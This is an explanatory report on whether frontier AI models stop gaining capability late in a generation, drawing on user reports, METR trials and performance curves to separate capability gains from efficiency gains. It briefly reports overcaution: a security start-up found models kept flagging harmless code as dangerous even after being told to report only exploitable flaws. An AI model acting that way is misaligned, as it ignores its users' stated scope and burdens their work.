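# Does frontier AI capability stall within a model generation? Telling capability gains from efficiency gains

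## What is a model generation, and what would it mean for capability to stall inside one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable ones, called frontier models, and release them in numbered versions. OpenAI, for example, followed GPT-5 with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and several more before moving on to GPT-6. Users often report that the last few versions before such a move bring little new ability. They say these versions do the same work with fewer tokens (the units of text, often pieces of words, that developers use to measure and bill a model's input and output), or come with better tools or packaged instructions for particular jobs, but can't solve much harder problems than before.

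That pattern, if real, is a late-generation stall. To check for it, we need a clear idea of what a generation is, and version numbers are a poor guide.

### How developers build a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer collects an enormous body of text and has the network predict each token from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the correct tokens. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), a disclosure that EU law requires, lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images.

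Pretraining produces the base model, a network that holds a great deal of knowledge about language, programming and the world but is awkward to use because it only continues text. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many other methods in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that pretraining has already created. The usual measure of a base model is its log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which is how badly it predicts the next token of unseen text on average, so lower is better.

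Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Part of it is imitation, in which the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning (RL). *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the version that matters most here, in which the model gets a difficult problem, writes out a chain of reasoning, and receives a grade for its answer. The algorithm then makes the reasoning behind good answers more likely and the reasoning behind bad ones less likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can grade the answers, so the developer can use it on a huge number of problems.

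Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, usefully separates three roles. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training gives it access to that knowledge, and the harness (the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, files and a working loop) lets it apply the knowledge. These roles probably overlap more than this suggests. The Decoder reported that Pachocki has questioned whether pretraining and RL are separate stages, because reasoning models build on what pretraining taught them.

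Post-training has also become a large part of training. Before GPT-5 came out, AI Futures Project estimated that post-training took up less than 5% of the training computation in older models such as GPT-4o, and guessed that it took up between 20% and 90% for GPT-5. Even the low end of that wide range means that a new version can keep its old base model and still be the product of a great deal of new training.

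RL produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes at great length, before they answer. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that gave it confidence in scaling up this training. Because these models can reason for a short or a long time, developers now offer effort settings. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that accompanies the release, OpenAI defines reasoning effort as the amount of thinking a model uses to work through a problem. It reports a curve across effort levels rather than a single score, as was earlier practice. Such a curve shows a model's score as a function of the tokens or money it may use on each task.

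So one version has a range of behaviours, and which part of that range people see matters when judging whether capability has stalled. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest effort settings, to capture the vast majority of usage, and its capability tests at maximum effort, to get an upper bound. Most people therefore use a model at much lower effort than its developer does when measuring capability.

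### Two ways to bound a generation

The obvious way to mark off a generation is by product name. OpenAI refers to a "GPT-5 series", and by name that generation lasted almost thirteen months, from the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 to the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Names are public, so anyone can apply this boundary.

Consecutive version numbers do not always belong to the same line of models, though. OpenAI has a "Thinking" line, which reasons at length, and an "Instant" line, which answers quickly, and each has skipped a number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) mainly compares the model with GPT-5.2 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. There was also no GPT-5.4 Instant, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses GPT-5.3 Instant as its baseline. A user who went from "5.3" to "5.4" and noticed a change, or the lack of one, may have been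 comparing two different kinds of product.

A name can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a reasoning model called o3 with very high scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. The o3 it released in April 2025 scored quite differently, and OpenAI confirmed to the benchmark's organisers that it was not the model they had tested in December. AI Futures Project thinks the two had different base models, GPT-4o for the first and the cheaper GPT-4.1 for the second. It also calculates that the December model used about 100 times as much computation on the puzzles.

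The other way to define a generation is by its base model, so that it includes every version built from the same pretraining run. EU law draws roughly the same line. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) summarizes the European Commission's guidance on the EU's AI Act, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under that guidance, anything the original developer does to a model after the large pretraining run is part of the same model's lifecycle and never makes a new model. The guidance also sets a threshold for modifications that use more than a third of the original model's computation, but it applies only to other companies that adapt the model.

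These boundaries divide the same products differently. OpenAI declares in its EU summary that it did not make GPT-5.2 by modifying or fine-tuning an earlier model. It says the same of a later version in the same series in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026), and of the next series in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). If OpenAI uses these words in the guidelines' sense, the name "GPT-5" covers at least two models from separate pretraining runs.

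Base-model quality divides the models in yet another way. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, discussed the chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). He saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, despite almost three years and several product names between them, and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. On his reading, the clearest break falls within the GPT-5 series, and there was little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

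Similar loss does not prove that two models share a base model. OpenAI declared GPT-5.2 a new model, yet it predicted text about as well as a much older one. Flat loss also does not imply flat capability. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Consistent with this, Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* found that the general capability of models with downloadable weights still rose at about half the usual pace when base-model loss was held constant.

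Developers rarely say which versions share a base model, so outsiders have to infer it. AI Futures Project describes OpenAI's line-up as a giant graph of models that are modifications of each other, which the company keeps secret, and tries to reconstruct the graph from two clues. One is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model has no information, because two models with different cutoffs very probably have different base models. The other is price, because larger models cost more to run. These are educated guesses, and other people's guesses differ. Among forum posters who argued over how the same models are related, one traced GPT-5 to GPT-4o's base model and another traced it to GPT-4.1's.

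The EU summaries have been of limited help. Each OpenAI summary covers the model it names and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but doesn't list those releases. AIAL, a research group that reviewed the first 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), had trouble telling which models many of them cover. It found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether Luna is the base for Sol or OpenAI had left Sol out. Google files one document for a whole family of Gemini models, while Anthropic and Mistral file separate documents within a family, which often show important differences between those models.

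Even with full disclosure, the line between generations would be somewhat unclear. Developers often train a small model on a large one's output, a process called distillation, and much of the small model's ability then comes from the large one. New base models benefit from older ones in a similar way. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated training data for GPT-6 Astra.

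It is therefore best to specify each time whether "generation" means models that share a name or models that share a base model. People who complain of a stall usually mean the name, because that is what they can see. But the most plausible cause of a stall is that further training of the same base model eventually has less capability left to draw out. A big improvement late in the GPT-5 series would be evidence against a stall among models that share the name. If the improvement came from a new pretraining run, though, it wouldn't show how far post-training can improve an older base model.

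### What can change between two versions

Even when two versions do share a base model, a good deal else may differ:

- **Post-training.** The developer can run more RL, add new kinds of task or use better graders. This changes the network itself.
- **Effort settings.** A new version may have a higher maximum or a different default. A change of default affects everyone who never touches the setting, and a higher maximum matters mainly on hard problems.
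- **Harness.** A model that can run its own code and read the error messages will fix mistakes that it would otherwise have left in, with no change to the network.
- **Skills.** These are packaged instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. An older model can often use the same package.
- **Price.** A price cut lets the user pay for more attempts or longer reasoning, and results may improve for that reason alone.
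- **Serving.** The developer chooses the hardware, the numerical precision of the calculations, and the rules that send a question to a faster or slower model. It can change any of these after launch.

The older version in a comparison may have changed too. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5.6 card that it keeps iterating on its models, and that its figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those in previous cards. Someone who compares today's new version with their memory of the old one from last spring is comparing across all of these changes at once. The claim that capability has stalled is only about capability gains, meaning rises in the best score a model can reach on a large budget. Efficiency gains, meaning the same score for fewer tokens, less money or less time, can continue during a stall.

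### The claim in its weak and strong forms

The claim that capability stalls within a generation is about the best score each version can reach on a generous budget, tracked from the generation's launch version to its last. In the weak form of the claim, this score grows more slowly over the last months than it did earlier in the generation. In the strong form, late growth is indistinguishable from zero. The strong form implies the weak one if early growth was real.

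The fair baseline for measuring early growth is the launch version. If "early growth" includes the jump from the previous generation to the launch version, the weak form becomes true almost by definition, since developers tend to save a new name for a big step.

Growth also has to be measured per month. GPT-5.1 arrived 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 only 29 days after that. If capability improved at a steady pace, the second step would be about 30% of the size of the first, and a user comparing one version with the next would wrongly perceive a slowdown.

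If capability improved at least as fast late in a generation as early in it, on the same tasks and at comparable budgets, that would be evidence against the weak form. One such generation would refute the claim that every generation slows down late. An evaluator would need several to refute a general tendency, and a typical generation has only a handful of versions from which to estimate the early and late rates.

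The strong form looks easier to refute, because one reliable late gain refutes it for that generation. However, whether a gain is "indistinguishable" from zero depends on the precision of the test. Suppose a model's score rises eight points in the first half of a generation and two points in the second. If the margin of error on each gain is one point, the late gain is between one and three points, so the weak form holds and the strong form fails. If the margin is four points, the late change is between a loss of two points and a gain of six. That range includes zero, but it also includes a late rate three quarters as high as the measured early one. An evaluator who reports "no detectable gain" from this result has mostly shown that the test is imprecise. Supporting the strong form requires a test that could have detected a modest gain and found none.

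Neither form implies that AI progress as a whole is ending. If every generation scored ten points higher than the last at launch and gained nothing afterwards, the strong form would be true of all of them, but the field would still improve with each new generation. Showing that overall progress was ending would require evidence that successive generations, from different developers, were bringing smaller and smaller gains.

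Recent evidence suggests that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found that capabilities accelerated around the time when developers began to use more RL, reasoning tokens and computation per answer. One of its metrics, based on the benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. WeirdML V2 allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Such fast progress could make stalls within a generation more common if developers move their staff and computers to the next base model early and leave the current one nearly unchanged.

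## What have users reported late in a generation, and how far can their impressions be trusted?

Complaints that new versions add little go back at least to early 2025. Most of the detailed ones come from people who use the models to write or check software. They see the models do real work, which benchmarks can only imitate. But other users have reported sudden jumps in ability, sometimes in the same version that disappointed someone else.

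### Reports of little or no progress

In March 2025, the founder of a start-up that used AI to look for security flaws in software wrote on an online forum that new models had barely improved its product for months. Moving to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 had helped so much that the product soon scored near the maximum on the company's own tests. The company then tried nearly every major release. It got a small gain from the next update of Sonnet, a smaller one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no significant gain from any other model, including OpenAI's early reasoning models. The founder said that most of the other start-up founders they had spoken to, who were working on different problems, had also seen new models score well on benchmarks and then produce mediocre results.

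This is better evidence than most user reports, because the company ran the same tests on each model and would have profited from any improvement. Tests on which models already score near the maximum can't show much further gain, but the founder also saw no significant change in how well the company's developers found new bugs. One problem was that models kept flagging harmless code as dangerous, even after the company explained that it wanted only flaws an attacker could reach and exploit. A model can get better at finding flaws and still do this. One commenter thought the early reasoning models were poor agents without a harness built for them. Another pointed to unpublished test questions kept by the search company Kagi, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 53% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 44%. The stall was probably real for this product but not general.

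Later models did much better at the same kind of work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* (February 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% on a test of finding known flaws in open-source software, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. An Anthropic employee said that Opus 4.6 had also found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, but Mowshowitz was unsure how impressive that was without more detail.

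Many more people were disappointed with GPT-5 in August 2025. If generations are defined by name, GPT-5 began a new one, so its reception can't be evidence of a stall late in the GPT-5 series. The case is less clear if they are defined by base model, since OpenAI's pretraining loss had barely moved since GPT-4. Cal Newport, who had reported on the subject for The New Yorker, found GPT-5 slightly better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* He argued that bigger pretraining runs had produced the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4, that this method then began to yield smaller gains, and that companies turned to post-training, which improves particular skills rather than all of them. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, told him that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful than those of 2024.

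Some signs of disappointment had little to do with capability. Within days of GPT-5's launch, more than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o, but people can prefer an old model for its manner. One commenter under Newport's post, a specialist with a PhD, called ChatGPT terrible at nearly everything in their field, but added that their employer's subscription offered only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. They then tried the reasoning version of GPT-5 on a puzzle from work. The answer was possibly better than GPT-4.1's would have been, but it included invented references.

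Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, responded to the same disappointment with measurements. He used the time horizon measured by the non-profit METR, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete with 50% reliability. It had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 185 days in 2024. Progress had sped up by this measure, but Greenblatt cautioned that a single bump from o3 could explain the difference. He was also somewhat disappointed, because he had thought even faster growth was plausible. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and said that GPT-5 prompted this update but was not the main reason for it.

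The releases of November and December 2025 then convinced many programmers, but not all, that a great deal had changed. In early 2026 one wrote on a forum that they had detected "basically no change since August". They had asked Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to build a note-taking app from scratch. It needed constant correction, whether they gave it a detailed specification and a step-by-step plan or let it choose its own approach.

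Another programmer, who worked on a codebase of a million lines, disagreed. They had asked both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to convert about 2,000 lines of tests from an old framework to a new one, and Opus made fewer mistakes and took a third of the time, at a similar cost. The first programmer replied that converting existing code may just be something these models are good at. The second agreed that Opus was no autonomous engineer, and thought that Anthropic's gains that year came from better planning and editing, not necessarily from higher intelligence. The two disagreed mostly because they had tried different tasks. Opus 4.6 followed in February and was well received.

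The next complaint came from professionals who had used Claude as their main coding tool for months. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026), written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, described Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, as a small improvement on Opus 4.6. The changes the firm's engineers noticed were features, such as sharper image input and an extra effort level, and a new way of splitting text into tokens, which Anthropic said could raise token use by up to 35%. The engineers' remaining criticisms of the models' code were more about style, design and speed than about whether it worked.

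These engineers' tasks could still reveal a large difference between models. In the same article, Kan and colleagues called GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a week after Opus 4.7, materially better than every other model at some tasks. Nearly all the firm's engineers had used only Claude until then, and most now switched between Claude and GPT-5.5. Kan and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as the first public release from a new, larger pretraining run. If so, their experience fits the idea that a new base model brings larger gains than updates to an old one. Their experience also counts against a stall within the GPT-5 generation, if generations are defined by name, because GPT-5.5 came out eight months into that series.

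In May 2026 Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the third minor update since Opus 4.5. Users discussed it on a site for programmers, but few had tried it yet, so they mostly judged the previous two updates. One could not firmly identify any improvement over Opus 4.5 as they remembered it, and admitted that the comparison was fuzzy. Another believed that all their productivity gains since November had come from better harnesses and a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), which had grown from 200,000 to a million tokens. A few had gone back to Opus 4.5 and were happier with it.

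Users who gave the models long jobs tended to disagree that capability had stalled. One said that Opus 4.7 had immediately completed tasks that Opus 4.6 could not, and others found that it went off track less often in long sessions. One user who kept to small tasks saw no practical advantage even in Opus over the cheaper Sonnet. This difference is informative because a general stall should have disappointed both groups.

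Anthropic's next big release, Claude Fable 5, began a new generation by name in June 2026. AINews' *Anthropic Claude Fable 5* relayed a score of 80.3% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, against 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #172* relayed results from a different benchmark, built from real professional projects in 55 occupations, on which Fable 5 performed about as well as GPT-5.5 and cost roughly four times as much per task. Both comparisons are with a rival's model, so they don't measure the step from Opus 4.8.

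By October 2026 the complaint had shifted from ability to price. The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. 李's *AI模型遭遇消费降级*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, repeats the main figure, that ten leading high-performance models' share of use fell from 55% in the first quarter of 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026. 李's article attributes the fall to cheaper models becoming good enough for everyday tasks, so that companies keep the expensive ones for hard problems.

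A fall in market share is poor evidence of a capability stall. The best models could become twice as capable and still lose share if most work doesn't need the extra capability. OpenRouter warns that its public rankings count tokens or requests, not users or spending. The third quarter also ended only four weeks after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so the figure mostly reflects older models. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports figures from the web-hosting company Vercel that put a model's half-life at six weeks, with most traffic going to models less than two months old. Customers may well be moving quickly to new models but choosing the cheap ones.

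### Reports of a jump

In *November Inflection* (2026), Martin Fowler, a well-known writer on software development, looks back on November 2025 as a turning point for programming with AI. He mainly credits Opus 4.5, combined with the Claude Code harness. He also names GPT-5.2, though it came out in December. He quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades and now directs agents. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had called the excitement about coding agents exaggerated, but by late January 2026 he was describing a phase shift.

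Fowler also cites Simon Willison, a programmer who tests new models on his blog. Willison came to see November as a moment when incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder coding problems become solvable. His first impression was different. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025), published on the day of the release, describes a weekend with a preview of the model. The model did most of the work on a new version of his database software, with 20 commits (saved sets of changes) across 39 files in two days. When the preview expired with a few tasks left, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and kept working at the same pace.

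Willison concluded that ordinary production coding was a worse test than he had expected, not that the models were equally good. His later view could mean that his weekend's tasks were too easy to show a real gain. It could also partly reflect improvements in Claude Code, other people's enthusiasm, or the Christmas break, which, as Fowler notes, gave busy people time to try the new tools.

A small improvement could go unnoticed on one job and feel like a threshold on another. Suppose a job has several steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a five-step job 90% of the time, and a model at 99% will finish it 95% of the time, a difference few people would notice. On a 100-step job, the success rates are 13% and 37%. These numbers are only illustrative, since real agents can catch some of their mistakes, but the same effect could lead people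 with long tasks to see a jump where people with short tasks see none.

There are more reports about Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In the reactions Mowshowitz collected, one user said they had watched it find very obscure bugs in a huge codebase just by reading the code. Another called it a step change for theoretical physics, where they had rated Opus 4.5 moderate to mediocre. These are first impressions from enthusiasts, and people who see no difference have less reason to post.

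Nicholas Carlini's experiment at Anthropic is stronger evidence, because he had tried the same kind of project with earlier versions. He asked the models to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce one that worked. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but could not compile any big real program. With Opus 4.6, a team of 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel. The work took almost 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000.

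This looks like a capability gain within a nominal generation, only about ten weeks after the previous version. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the model itself. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI progress, asked how much effort had gone into the elaborate testing system that kept the agents on track. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the project very cherry-picked, because writing a compiler suits AI unusually well. On benchmarks, Opus 4.6 made large gains on some tests and none on others. One gain came mostly from using more tokens, and in another case Opus 4.6 matched its predecessor's score at about half the cost.

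### Why users can miss a real gain

Willison blames his own lack of hard tests. He used to keep a collection of tasks slightly too hard for the best models, but models solved them one by one and he did not replace them. When models can already do nearly all of a user's tasks, the user has almost no way to notice that a new model is better.

Users can easily miss a halving of a model's failure rate. If someone gives a model 40 tasks a week, and the old version fails 5% of them and the new version 2.5%, they will see an average of one failure a week instead of two, and by chance will often see the reverse. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 900 tasks with each version. They would need only about 60 with each if the tasks were hard enough that the old version solved 10% and the new one 30%. This is why Willison advises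 people to write down the tasks that models fail and try them again on later versions. He would also like developers to publish examples of prompts that failed on the last model and work on the new one.

Users' expertise also limits how far their impressions can be trusted. One participant in the Opus 4.8 discussion pointed out that people can tell a good answer from a great one only up to their own level.

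Users often rely on memory to compare versions, because they rarely give the old and new ones the same task side by side. A model's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, even when nothing has changed. Users also change what they ask for. Some of the developers METR studied said that once they had AI agents, they took on different kinds of tasks, choosing work that suited the tools. If people hand over harder jobs whenever a model improves, they may see failures about as often as before and feel that the model hasn't improved.

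Users' disappointment also reflects how far a model fell short of their hopes, which can be very high for a numbered release. Wildeford's *GPT-5* gives the example of o3, which seemed underwhelming on release because the December 2024 results had raised hopes so high. Similarly, Greenblatt measured a faster trend in 2025 than before, but still revised his forecasts downward because he had allowed for an even faster one.

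Finally, the service can get worse without any announcement. In the spring of 2026, many users accused Anthropic of deliberately weakening Opus 4.6 before it launched Opus 4.7. Anthropic denied this, but on 23 April, as Kan and colleagues recount, it published a postmortem describing three bugs, which had lasted from 4 March to 7 April, 26 March to 10 April, and 16 to 20 April. Together they affected practically all Claude Code users. Several SemiAnalysis engineers had noticed something wrong in those weeks and begun to doubt their own judgement. O'Reilly (2026), a technology publisher, noted in its monthly trends report that Claude Code had been a favourite until its performance slipped, and that many developers then switched to other tools.

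In March and early April, bugs made Opus 4.6 look worse than it was, so its successor would have looked better by comparison. Opus 4.7 then came out at about the time the last bug appeared, so early adopters may have tried it when it was performing worst. Depending on the week they compared the versions, the same user could have overestimated the improvement or seen a decline in the model that wasn't real. Users who noticed a drop in quality were right that something had changed, but those who blamed the model were mistaken, because the bugs had caused it.

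### Why users can feel a gain that isn't there

The best evidence that people misjudge AI's help comes from a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from those projects, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then chose at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use any AI tool or none. Most of those who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, using Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

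Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut it by 20%. But the tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers themselves reported how long each task took, and those times revealed the slowdown. They also predicted fairly well which tasks would take long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times both with and without AI. But they misjudged the effect of the AI. In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the results and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's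 suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt quicker, but the researchers found no clear evidence that people were giving up speed for ease.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and had strict standards, which left the AI less room to help. The trial also compared AI with no AI, rather than one version with the next. Even after many hours of use, though, experienced people misjudged the AI's effect by about 39 percentage points and got its direction wrong. The difference between two neighbouring versions is probably much smaller than that. If users overrated every version by the same amount, the error would cancel out when they compared two of them, but nobody has shown that the error is constant. Because these developers overestimated the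 AI's help, the trial casts more doubt on reports of a jump than on reports of a stall.

In August 2025, METR started trying to repeat the measurement with newer models, and it collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten had taken part in the original trial, and their tasks now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. The interval for the returning developers also overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial, so their apparent change from slower to faster is uncertain.

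The bigger problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. The study therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. Time also became harder to measure, because developers now worked on something else while an agent was running.

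METR calls these data very weak evidence about the size of any change. Even so, METR (2026) judged in its February progress report that recent models materially speed up developers, unlike those of early 2025. This matches the direction of users' impressions from late 2025, but the study can't date the change to November or separate the effect of better models from that of better harnesses.

To get around the difficulties of the experiment, METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about how much more value they produced with AI than without it. They estimated 1.3 times as much for March 2025 and 2 times as much for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times as much by March 2027. As a group, these users perceived strong improvement over a year in which others were reporting stalls. Their estimate for March 2025 falls within the months when METR's trial measured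 a slowdown, although the trial measured speed rather than value and most of its participants were different. An O'Reilly article adds that METR's own research staff, who knew best how wrong such estimates had been before, reported the lowest gains of any subgroup.

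## What separates a capability gain from an efficiency gain?

Many people who see no new ability in the last versions of a generation do notice that those versions use fewer tokens. The versions may only be more efficient, or they may also be more capable in ways that show up only at token budgets these people never use. One test at one setting can't distinguish these cases, so an evaluator has to compare versions across a range of budgets.

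### The performance curve

A model's performance curve S(B) gives its score on a fixed set of tasks when it can use at most B on each task, measured in tokens, money or minutes. The curve usually rises with B at first, because a model that can reason for longer catches more of its own mistakes, and then flattens at a score called the ceiling.

A capability gain raises the ceiling. An efficiency gain moves the curve to the left, so that the model reaches an old score on a smaller budget. To measure it, pick a score s and find the smallest budget on which each version reaches it:

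efficiency gain at score s = old budget for s ÷ new budget for s

A ratio of 4 means that the new version needs a quarter of the old version's budget to reach the same score. The ratio may be 4 at one score and 1 at another, so it means little without the score. It is undefined for scores above the old version's ceiling, because the old version could not reach them on any budget.

Suppose an old model solves 40% of the tasks at 10,000 tokens per task and gains about six percentage points with each doubling of tokens, reaching 60% at 100,000. Its ceiling is 62%. Version A has the same ceiling but needs only a quarter as many tokens for every score, so it reaches 60% at 25,000. This is a fourfold efficiency gain. Version B matches the old model up to 100,000 tokens but reaches 75% at a million.

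| Tokens per task | Old model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40% | 52% | 40% |
| 25,000 | 48% | 60% | 48% |
| 100,000 | 60% | about 61% | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | about 62% | about 62% | 75% |

Someone who uses 10,000 tokens per task sees a big improvement from A and none from B. At a million tokens, B improves the score a lot, while A only lowers the bill. At 100,000 tokens, neither changes the score much, though A would let the user cut token use by three quarters and still solve 60% of the tasks.

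Most people probably use models at low effort settings, towards the left of such a table. If a developer released B, most of its customers could truthfully report no change. If it released A, many would report a jump in ability, though a customer with a large budget could correctly reply that the model solved nothing new. This may explain part of the disagreement between people who gave Claude long jobs and people who gave it short ones, since long jobs use more tokens.

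### Is an efficiency gain a real gain?

There is a good argument that an efficiency gain is a capability gain. At 10,000 tokens, version A solves 12 more tasks per hundred than the old model did. A user with that budget can't tell this from an increase in ability, and has no practical reason to care about the difference. Every user has some budget, so a score on an unlimited budget doesn't reflect what any user gets. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* quotes an early customer who calls previous Opus models the best available but "cost prohibitive", and says the new one is cheap enough to use for most tasks. That customer can now use Opus for work they couldn't afford to give it before.

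But anyone willing to use 40,000 tokens per task could already get those 12 extra solutions from the old model. The efficiency gain made them available to more people without expanding the set of tasks AI can do. For some questions, such as whether a model can find a new proof or break into a well-defended computer system, that set is what matters, because one well-funded laboratory or government is enough to get the result.

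With a capability gain, by contrast, the old model should fail however much its user spends. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* describes a task in which a model had to write code to rebuild a machine part in 3D from a drawing it couldn't view directly. Opus 5 wrote an image-analysis program to extract the shapes from the raw pixels, and succeeded repeatedly. No competing model with the same setup succeeded in five attempts. This is the right kind of evidence for a capability gain, though five attempts are far fewer than an unlimited budget would allow, and Anthropic chose the example.

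The reply gets weaker as the efficiency gain gets larger. With a fourfold gain, the richer user is someone with a more expensive subscription, but with a ten-thousandfold gain there may be no such user, and a task that was possible only in principle becomes possible in practice. Some limits also remain however much a user spends. Claude Fable 5.1 can take in a million tokens at once, so a job that produces three million forces it to summarise or discard earlier work. A model that did the same job in a third of the tokens could keep all its work in context, and might succeed for that reason.

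Both sides are right about different things. Efficiency gains benefit users, and large ones can be worth more to most people than a higher capability ceiling. But they aren't evidence against a stall, which concerns only the ceiling.

### Where the distinction gets difficult

The curves for versions A and B cross somewhere between 100,000 and a million tokens, so neither version is better at every budget. The same thing happens with real products. In *Opus 5* (2026), Artificial Analysis compared models on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks that the company runs itself. Claude Opus 5 was on the cost frontier, meaning that no other model scored at least as high for less money, but only at high scores. At lower effort settings it was just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. A company with easy work and a company with hard work could both have tested the models carefully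 and chosen differently. When curves cross, a single efficiency ratio is misleading, and the evaluator has to say at which budgets each version is ahead.

Testers also rarely reach the ceiling. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 at all five of its effort settings. Between the lowest and highest settings, the model's total output on the index rose from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million, and its score rose from 58 to 66. Moving from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score from 65 to 66 and the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. The score was still rising at the highest setting, although slowly relative to the cost, so a developer's "maximum" score is a lower bound on the ceiling. In practice, an evaluator can only compare two versions at the largest budget that both received, and should report that budget.

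Even the highest effort setting doesn't guarantee that a model will use a lot of compute, because the model determines when to stop. On a test of realistic office work, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort took 24 turns per task (a turn is one round of thinking and acting), while GPT-5.6 Sol took 45. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra also scored about 45 points lower than Sol on the test's Elo scale, which rates models by comparing their work in pairs. We can't tell from the score at one setting whether Astra is worse at this work or stopped too early.

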